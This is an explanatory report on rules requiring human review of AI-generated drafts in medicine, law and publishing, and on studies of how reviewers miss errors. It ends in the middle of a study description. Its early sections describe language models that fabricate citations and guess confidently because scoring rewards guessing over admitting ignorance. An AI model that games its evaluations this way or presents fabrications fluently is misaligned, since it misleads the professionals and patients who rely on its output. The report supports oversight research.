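# Human review requirements for AI-generated content in medicine, law and publishing: what they assume and where they break down

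## What does it mean for a person to review AI-generated content, and what does that assume?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Doctors use it to draft notes of consultations, lawyers to draft court filings, and researchers and journalists to draft articles. All three fields usually impose a human review requirement, a rule that a person must check the generated content before anyone uses, sends, files or publishes it. This reviewer may be a clinician, a lawyer, a judge, an editor or a peer reviewer (a specialist who assesses a paper for a journal). The requirement lets a profession benefit from the software's speed while keeping a human answerable for the result. Whether it also keeps errors out depends on what kinds of error the software makes and what the reviewer does with the draft.

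### How a language model comes to write false things

The programs that write these drafts are language models, which are large statistical models of text. In a stage called pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of writing, until it gives high probability to strings of words that resemble that writing and low probability to strings that do not. To answer a request, the model builds a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from those probabilities. No step in this procedure checks the finished sentence against the facts, so a false sentence can be highly probable and come out in the same good grammar and confident tone as a true one.

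*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-fitted model will still produce some kinds of error even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof compares generating text with judging whether a given string is a valid output. A program that generated only valid text could also make that judgment, so generating is at least as hard as judging, and the error rate in generated text is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging. Models judge poorly when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case numbers, page references and paper titles seem to be much the same kind of fact.

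Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how the field scores its models. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings builds that preference into the model.

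It is unclear how far developers can fix the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must make such errors on some inputs. It also cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence in an answer roughly matches how often it is right. The model therefore contains a usable warning signal, but a reviewer who receives only the finished prose does not see it. The reviewer does see that the prose is fluent, and *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process.

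### Three kinds of error and three kinds of review

Fabrication is content with no basis in any source. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The second gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and the third gave yet another and placed it at MIT in 2007. None of the titles or years was correct. A reviewer can find an error like this without much expertise by searching a catalogue for the dissertation and seeing that it isn't listed.

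Misrepresentation is harder to find because the source exists. Suppose a draft brief cites a real appeal decision for the rule that a landlord must give sixty days' notice. The name, court and year are correct, and a database search brings up the case. But the judges never discussed notice. Only someone who reads the decision and can understand a legal judgment will find that out.

An omission gives the reviewer nothing to look up. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once gave her a rash. The software's draft note accurately records her symptoms, the examination and a prescription for an antibiotic, but leaves out the allergy. To notice the gap, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, go back to the recording, or know that this kind of note should mention allergies and wonder why it doesn't.

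Professionals, and often the rules they follow, use "review" for three activities that differ a good deal in what they can find. Reading means going through the draft by itself. Checking means comparing the draft with its sources. Redoing means working out the answer afresh and comparing the two results. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo, an independent researcher, presents a thought experiment with invented times. Two analysts have the same AI draft, a one-page brief containing figures from three companies' filings, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the filings and corrects two wrong figures, finishing in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it, and finishes in six. Both could truthfully report that they had reviewed the brief, and their signatures would not show the difference.

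Reading a draft catches statements that contradict each other, such as a patient who is 42 in one line and 24 in another, or that contradict something the reviewer already knows. It will not catch an invented case with a plausible name. Checking each statement against its source will, and it also catches misrepresentations if the reviewer reads the source instead of only confirming that it exists. Even a careful check can miss omissions, because looking up the statements in a draft doesn't reveal what was left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to work from the source to the draft. Redoing the work offers the best chance of exposing an omission, since the reviewer's own version will probably contain the missing item, but it takes about as long as not using the AI at all, which in Lijo's example is the full ninety minutes.

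### Five things a review requirement takes for granted

A rule that simply orders a person to check AI-generated content assumes that the reviewer has everything needed to keep errors out: the skill to recognise an error, the time to look for one, sources and tools to check against, independence from the draft and from any other reviewer, and the authority to reject what the software has written.

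The skill a reviewer needs depends on the error. An assistant with a library login can discover that a dissertation was invented, but noticing that an allergy has been left out takes clinical training. Rules usually address this by requiring a qualified reviewer. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an opinion piece Tate and Yang wrote after an industry panel in New Zealand, describes how workplaces can lose such reviewers. Some employees now generate proposals and reports in fields where they have no expertise and send them to the experts for a "sanity check". The experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who may replace them are more inclined to trust what the software wrote.

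Time is the assumption that is easiest to put into symbols. Naito writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of drafts that arrive in a period, L the time one draft needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. A reviewer with 35 hours a week and drafts that need half an hour each can handle 70 (the numbers are illustrative). If 140 arrive, either half of them get no review or each gets fifteen minutes. Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, though he cites evidence of the effect from patent offices: after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less, granted more, and granted patents of lower average validity. Generative AI raises V cheaply. Tate and Yang describe a 50-page report that takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and then takes the reviewer hours, and they report that reviewers who cannot keep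 up sometimes "let it go".

Reviewers who cannot see the sources can read AI-generated content but cannot check it. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, describes a hypothetical university employee who handles students' requests for help through an AI system. The employee sees a summary of each message and three options: approve, edit or refer. If the summary omits something important, nothing on the screen will show it, so even a skilled employee with plenty of time may have no way to find the error.

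Independence is the assumption that people most easily overlook. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft already has an answer in mind and may look for reasons to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Hospitals had the same problem with double-checking drugs long before AI. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague hears the answer before checking it, and a person who reviews an AI draft is nearly always in the same position. ISMP's alternative is for each person to work out the dose separately and compare afterwards, which is redoing in the sense above.

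Reviewers may have the authority to reject a draft on paper but not in practice. In the Kent post's example, a system's design favours approval if approving takes one click but rejecting takes several steps and a written reason. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a larger example involving automated decisions rather than generated text. Between 2014 and 2019, a Polish system sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the software, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

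*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, reaches a similar list by a different route. It argues that a person supervising an AI system is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to act well), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power covers authority, and epistemic access covers skill and sources. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention to a dull task, which more time alone does not provide. The five assumptions leave out fitting intentions, which require the reviewer to want to find the error. The EDPS illustrates this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, in which many employees passed debt notices without proper review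 while their targets rewarded volume.

Of the five, only skill comes from the reviewer. Employers and software designers largely determine the other four, even where the rule makes the person who signs responsible. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) ties the effectiveness of oversight to how organisations design and carry it out.

### How many errors get through

The effect of review on the final product comes down to one multiplication. Call the errors that remain after review the residual errors, and the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects the detection rate. Then

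residual errors = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Naito writes the same expression as Vp(1 − d). Suppose a hospital or law firm produces 1,000 drafts, and 5% of them contain one serious error each, for a total of 50 errors. A reviewer who detects and corrects 90% of the errors leaves 5, while one who detects and corrects 30% leaves 35, yet both satisfy a rule that a person must review every draft.

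The organisation will find it hard to tell the two apart because it sees only the errors that somebody catches, as Naito notes. It records 45 corrections in one case and 15 in the other. A manager with no other information might well conclude that the second team has better software. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would also make 15 corrections if only about 1.7% of drafts had errors. To find out which explanation is right, somebody has to audit a sample of reviewed drafts and count the remaining errors.

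The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer's instructions and the type of error, so a single detection rate for "human review" means little unless the reader knows both. In one simulation from ISMP's list of medication studies, a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. In another simulation, nurses who double-checked caught every wrong vial but only a third of the dosing errors.

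Whether a reviewer finds an error also depends on how long they spend looking. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further gain in detection takes longer than the last, so if κ is five minutes, a detection rate of 30% takes a little under two minutes per draft, and 90% takes eleven and a half.

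The same model gives a reason to doubt that better software will, by itself, reduce residual errors. Suppose a missed error takes ten hours to fix, a caught one takes ten minutes, and the reviewer knows the error rate and chooses the checking time that minimises total time. If 5% of the 1,000 drafts contain errors, this reviewer catches 83% of them, and eight or nine bad drafts go out. If the error rate drops to 2%, the reviewer spends about half as long on each draft and catches 58%, so eight or nine bad drafts still go out. That number starts to fall only when the error rate drops below about 0.85%, where checking is no longer worth the time. Lijo has tested the model's predictions only on AI reviewers, not on people, but the model shows why one cannot lower the error rate in the formula and assume that the detection rate will stay the same.

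### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than any other error, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Of the 50 errors in the example, 8 remain instead of 20. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20 remain. If each relies on the other to check carefully, the result is no better and can be worse, because each then misses more than 40%.

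Measured results fall at several points in this range. Researchers who compile systematic reviews of medical studies often have two people screen the same abstracts separately. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one screener missed 13% of the relevant studies and two missed about 3%. That is close to the just under 2% that two screeners would have missed if their errors had been fully independent.

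*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested how seeing the first person's work affects the second. Participants searched images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent solo inspectors would together have found 65%, so working in a pair did no harm. In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. They spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors, though the pairs still found more targets than individuals.

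Cymek also describes an earlier laboratory study in which people checked a text, rather than images, for errors. The second person to check the document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first was a highly reliable colleague, but not when that colleague was less reliable. A fluent AI draft probably looks to most readers like the work of a reliable colleague, so they may check it less carefully too, although the first checker in the study was a person.

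The arithmetic requires independent checks, which are rare in ordinary hospital work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised simulation in which independent double-checking improved detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers, and added about five minutes for each set of medications.

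Even reviewers who work in separate rooms can miss the same error. ISMP distinguishes slips that arise within one person, such as an arithmetic mistake, from errors that the surroundings cause, such as misreading a confusing label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but may well misread the same label. Similarly, two lawyers who rely on the same faulty summary of a case will both miss the same misrepresentation in a brief, however carefully they read it.

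## What do the rules in medicine, law and publishing require?

Few of the rules that require professionals to review AI-generated text define what a review is. A California statute uses "read and reviewed" without defining either term, and a Texas statute refers doctors to a medical board's standards for patient records. The European Union has the fullest definition, but it appears in non-binding guidelines. The rules also differ in what a reviewer gains by reviewing, which affects how much harm a careless review can do.

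### Duties and exemptions

Most human review requirements are duties, so a professional who doesn't check the text breaks the rule. Some laws instead contain a review exemption, which means that once a person has reviewed the content, the law no longer requires some other safeguard, such as a label telling readers that software wrote the text. California's law on messages to patients and the EU's law on published text both contain a review exemption, and US law on medical devices has a similar provision.

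A nominal review can do more damage when it exempts a text from labelling. Take the earlier example of 1,000 drafts containing 50 serious errors, and suppose a label would lead readers to question one error in five (an invented figure). If the drafts are labelled but nobody reviews them, 40 errors go unchallenged. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors and the label is removed, 5 remain. But if the reviewer skims and catches only 10%, 45 remain with nothing to alert readers, which is worse than labelling the drafts without reviewing them. Replacing the label with a review helps readers only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors than the label would have led readers to question.

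A rule could also require both the label and professional review. If the reviewer skims, keeping the label reduces the number of unchallenged errors from 45 to 36, provided that readers stay as alert as before. They might be less alert if the label also said that a professional had approved the text.

### Messages to patients in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on display throughout an online chat, and is spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

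Neither requirement applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. A reviewed message can therefore omit both the disclaimer and the instructions for reaching a person.

The law defines a provider as anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that governs the health professions. This includes physicians, nurses, dentists, optometrists and acupuncturists. The reviewer doesn't have to know the patient or work in the relevant specialty. On the wording alone, an optometrist who read a message about chemotherapy would satisfy the exemption, although other rules limit what an optometrist may do.

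The California Legislature did not define "reviewed" or require a record of the review. The phrase "read and reviewed" suggests that reviewing means more than reading. Even so, a doctor who only glances at the message before sending it could claim the exemption.

Earlier versions of the bill required more labelling. One version, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, still required the disclaimer on reviewed messages but allowed it to mention the review. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of the 27 June 2024 version lists a new exemption for reviewed messages but also describes a label stating that AI had generated the message and a human had reviewed it. These two provisions are hard to reconcile. The enacted law keeps only the exemption, so a patient who receives a reviewed message need not be told that AI was involved.

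State regulators enforce the law against licensed facilities and clinics through their ordinary licensing powers, and physicians answer to one of the state's two medical boards. The Medical Board of California expected the law to add only minor costs, from handling complaints. But patients are badly placed to complain, because they can't tell whether a message without a disclaimer came from a doctor who wrote it personally, a doctor who reviewed an AI draft, or a clinic that broke the law. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclaimer duty as existing law in August 2026.

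### Medical records in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment, if they meet three conditions. They must act within the scope of their licence, no other law may forbid the use, and they must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A House amendment supplied these conditions. Practitioners must also tell their patients that they use AI, even if they review the records.

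The Act directs the Board and several other agencies to adopt rules "as necessary", but it is unclear whether the Board has written any standards specifically for AI-created records. Its general rule requires a record to be complete, contemporaneous and legible, but does not specify how a doctor should check one. The completeness requirement still gives a reviewer some help, because a note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy is incomplete even if the rest is accurate. Brockway, in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a summary for the Texas Medical Liability Trust, restates the review condition in the same general terms as the Act. The Act also does not specify how physicians should tell patients about their use of AI, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

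The duty may also be narrower than it looks, because it covers "all records created with artificial intelligence" only as a condition for using AI diagnostically. A doctor might use an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note, only to write up what was said. That doctor could argue that this is not a diagnostic purpose and that the section doesn't apply. The argument is much weaker if the software also suggests a diagnosis.

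The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. After three violations, the practitioner's regulator may discipline them and may suspend or revoke their licence. Regulators must investigate any credible allegation, but they would have to decide what counts as an adequate review before they could find that a doctor had failed to carry one out.

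### Software that lets a doctor check its reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and the maker may have to pass the agency's review before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information and make its recommendations to health professionals, not patients. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

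This resembles a review exemption, but it requires only that doctors have the chance to review the software's suggestions. A program that shows the patient data and the treatment guideline behind a suggested drug may qualify even if doctors accept every suggestion without reviewing it. In its guidance, reissued in January 2026, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how they validated it.

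Language models do not fit this condition well. A model can easily produce reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are also generated text. They may not reflect how the model arrived at the recommendation, and they can contain fabrications. To check the recommendation, a doctor needs the underlying guideline or test result, not just the model's reasons.

### Court filings

American lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before anyone used a language model to write one. In civil cases in federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or a litigant without a lawyer, to sign every filing. By presenting the filing, the signer certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer certifies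 this to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A court may impose sanctions if the certification is false.

Rule 11 applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft. A brief has no support in existing law if it relies on an invented case or cites a real one for something the judges never decided. The certification is less useful against omissions, since it concerns what the filing contains. A separate rule of professional conduct requires lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that go directly against their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned them.

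The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body of lawyers, applied these older duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Before submitting AI-generated material to a court, a lawyer must review it, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. The ABA counts a failure to include controlling authority as an error, so lawyers must check for omissions too. Managers and supervisors must also set policies and make sure the people under them follow the rules. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers are disciplined under their own state's conduct rules.

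Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check other work depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas may need to verify less than one who uses it to state the law. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller set of the contracts and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, they do not necessarily have to read the rest.

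That is a sensible way to save time, but a test on a few documents can miss a high error rate. If 14% of the tool's summaries were wrong, a lawyer who checked 20 of them would find no errors about one time in twenty. In a set of 500 contracts, that error rate would mean 70 wrong summaries. A lawyer who checked 100 without finding an error could rule out, with about 95% confidence, any error rate above about 3%, or 15 of the 500. The ABA does not say how large the test should be.

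Some judges required more than a signature. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas ordered lawyers to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case. It had to state either that no part of any filing would come from generative AI, or that a human would check any AI-drafted language for accuracy, using print reporters (the published volumes of court decisions) or traditional legal databases. The order is unusual in naming the sources the reviewer must use. But the lawyer signed the certificate before there was any draft to check, so it was only a promise, with no evidence that anyone later kept it.

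The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed that lawyers certify with their filings that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for what they filed. That decision is defensible, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may well sign a certificate without reading it too. But a certificate could still alert a lawyer who had not realised that the software produces fake cases. Florida has since adopted a court rule on verifying authorities (No. SC2026-0673, 2026).

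### Text published to inform the public

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers (people and organisations that use an AI system professionally) to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

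The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, interpret "public interest" broadly. The term covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council, a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a disease, and a listed company's report to investors. It excludes private professional correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client, so a doctor's letter to a patient would normally fall outside Article 50(4).

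Points 133 to 138 of the guidelines cover the exemption and set a much higher standard than California's three words. The European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is the minimum. The alternative is editorial control, which means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses that authority. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is having an editorial policy, passing the text through automated review or giving it "cursory editorial approval".

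A reviewer who only reads the draft cannot claim the exemption, because checking facts requires consulting a source. It is less clear whether the reviewer must also look for omissions. An "examination of the substance" by someone who knows the subject ought to find them, but the Commission's minimum requirement is accuracy.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If an editor approves an article and the newspaper's software then shortens it for phones, the short version counts as AI-generated text and needs a label or a review of its own. Neither AB 3030 nor SB 1188 has a provision like this. If a California doctor reads a draft message and then tells the software to make it friendlier, the patient receives a different text from the one the doctor reviewed.

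Some of the Commission's examples are looser than its definition. One text that qualifies is an AI-generated public safety warning that a public official has "approved" before it goes out. Nothing in the example shows that the official knows about storms or floods, or checked any facts. Given the definition, a reader would naturally assume both, but an agency in a hurry could conclude that approval alone is enough. The examples of texts that don't qualify are easier to apply. They include articles that another AI system edits before a human superficially checks their grammar.

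The position of news organisations is also uncertain. The Commission lets media companies claim the exemption by relying on their existing editorial processes and professional standards. Readers lose nothing by this when an editor reads every article closely, but other newsrooms publish minor items after a quick look, which may be the sort of cursory approval that the guidelines exclude elsewhere. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50(4) means.

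### Policies, names and missing records

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, covers how a publisher can show that it reviews its text. Signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and media companies may use their existing procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

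For everyone else, the policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the organisational measures and staff that the signatory devotes to review. But the European Commission code expressly does not require signatories to document individual reviews, though they may record more if they wish.

There are reasons not to require a log of every check. A small charity that publishes a weekly newsletter might find one a burden, and a newspaper's log could expose confidential sources. In its questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission also presents the code as adding no obligations to those in the Act, which does not mention a log. Without one, however, a signatory can document its policy in full and have no evidence that anyone applied it to a particular article.

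The code is voluntary but has legal value. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must convince national authorities that their own measures are good enough. Signing does not by itself guarantee compliance, according to the law firm Bristows' summary, *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the part on labelling, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the news company Delfi. That part also covers deepfakes, so the number does not show how many signatories publish AI-generated text without a label.

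A deployer that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the European Commission guidelines, a journalist who uses AI on an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer, so the organisation is fined and the journalist who skipped the check is not liable under the Act, though the employer may discipline them. In American courts, the lawyer who signed the filing can be sanctioned personally.

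### Research papers

Medical journals treat disclosure and review as separate duties. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI and to describe how. Authors should also carefully review and edit the output, because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. The ICMJE holds humans responsible for everything they submit, including the attribution of quoted material. Authors may not list a chatbot as a co-author, because software can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy.

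The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on misconduct, takes the same view. Authors must disclose which AI tool they used and how, and they are fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts that AI produced. Neither body fines anyone, but journals enforce the rules by rejecting a manuscript or by correcting or retracting a published paper, and an author's employer may take the matter further.

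Authors must disclose AI use even if they have reviewed the work carefully, so a peer reviewer or reader can still learn that AI contributed to the paper. By contrast, one of the Commission's examples of the EU's exemption is an AI-altered academic blog post, which needs no label if the research centre that runs the blog has put it through internal peer review and takes editorial responsibility for it.

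### How the texts deal with skill, time, tools and evidence

| Rule | Who reviews | Time for review | Sources or tools | Evidence of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Any licensed or certified health care provider | No provision | No provision | None |
| SB 1188 | The practitioner who uses the AI | No provision | Depends on the Medical Board's standards | No separate record in the Act |
| FDA exemption | A health professional | Excludes software for urgent decisions | Software must let the user review its basis | None; the design is what counts |
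| Rule 11 | The lawyer or litigant who signs | One factor in what is reasonable | No provision | The signature |
| Opinion 512 | The lawyer, with duties for supervisors | Depends on tool and task | Prior testing can reduce checking | None |
| Article 50(4), with guidelines and code | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | Overview of staff, for signatories outside the media | Fact-checking | A policy and a named person |
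| ICMJE and COPE | The authors | No provision | No provision | Disclosure of AI use, not of checking |

The rules most often address skill, but they usually measure it by a licence or a role. Only the Commission's guidelines tie the reviewer's knowledge to the subject of the text. Rule 11 allows a reviewer with no training, since a litigant without a lawyer makes the same certification as an attorney. For research papers the measure is authorship, although a paper by a surgeon and a statistician may contain AI-generated passages that only one of them can judge.

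None of the rules sets a minimum time for review, and those that mention time treat it in opposite ways. The FDA regards software for urgent decisions as outside its exemption, because a clinician probably has no time to review the basis of the recommendation. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983, by contrast, listed the time available to the signer as one factor in whether an inquiry was reasonable. A lawyer with a deadline that afternoon may therefore not have to check as much as one with a month, though it takes only minutes to look up whether a case exists.

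The ABA allows a lawyer who spends fifteen minutes entering information into an AI tool to charge for that time and for the time it takes to review the draft for accuracy and completeness. A lawyer who bills by the hour therefore has no financial reason to skip the review. A hospital doctor, by contrast, usually can't charge for the time spent checking a message.

The EU code comes closest to making an employer provide the time, since signatories outside the media must describe the staff they have allocated to review. But to apply Naito's inequality, an authority would also need the number of texts and the time each one takes, which nobody has to report. It could learn that a publisher has two qualified reviewers, but not whether they handle ten articles a week or a thousand.

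The rules almost never require the reviewer to be independent of the person who generated the text. Authors following the ICMJE rules review text that they asked the software to write, and so do most lawyers who sign a brief they drafted with AI. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, but its definition doesn't exclude the person who wrote the prompt. An expert blogger who generates an article, checks its facts and accepts responsibility for publishing it would seem to qualify for the exemption without anyone else reviewing the text. This may be reasonable for a one-person publication.

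The lack of records makes all of the rules hard to enforce, because an inspector can't infer much about the review from the finished text. In the example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, 95% of the texts will be free of serious errors even if the reviewer approves them all unread. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors raises that to 96.5%, and one who catches 90% raises it to 99.5%. An inspector who examined 100 approved texts would expect to find five errors from the reviewer who read nothing and three or four from the one who caught 30%, which is too small a difference to tell them apart with any confidence. A single error is also weak evidence of poor review, since even the reviewer who catches 90% misses five in the 1,000 drafts.

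## Can qualified professionals spot the errors in a draft they are given?

The rules mostly judge a reviewer's skill by their licence or professional role. Researchers can test whether that is enough by planting errors in drafts, giving the drafts to qualified people and counting the errors that remain. The experiments described here, most of which used doctors, suggest that qualified people often miss errors they have the knowledge to recognise.

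### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

The most direct test is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-generated draft reply that the physician could edit before "sending".

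Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors found in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

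Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. At that rate, reviewers would miss about 33 of the 50 serious errors in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts.

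Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that counted edits as evidence of review would have recorded those messages as checked.

The physicians' impressions were no better as evidence. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate.

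The sample was small. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. The exercise was also a simulation. In practice, a doctor who knows the patient might remember that the child has diabetes, but one with a full inbox might read less carefully than a study volunteer.

Biro and colleagues had no control group of physicians who wrote their replies without drafts. Some of the 20 physicians might have given the same outdated vaccine advice unaided, so the study can't show how much harm the drafts caused. But it measured how often the physicians removed errors from the drafts, which human review requirements rely on reviewers to do.

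### What happens when the software gives doctors wrong advice

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the flawed advice, so the flaws probably explain any large difference between the groups. Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

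Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

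Both groups in the first trial had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect ones reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. In a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

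These participants were solving cases with advice, which is not quite the same as approving a finished text, and their scores don't translate directly into an error detection rate. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring one. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians were each given 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and writes an answer from them. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own.

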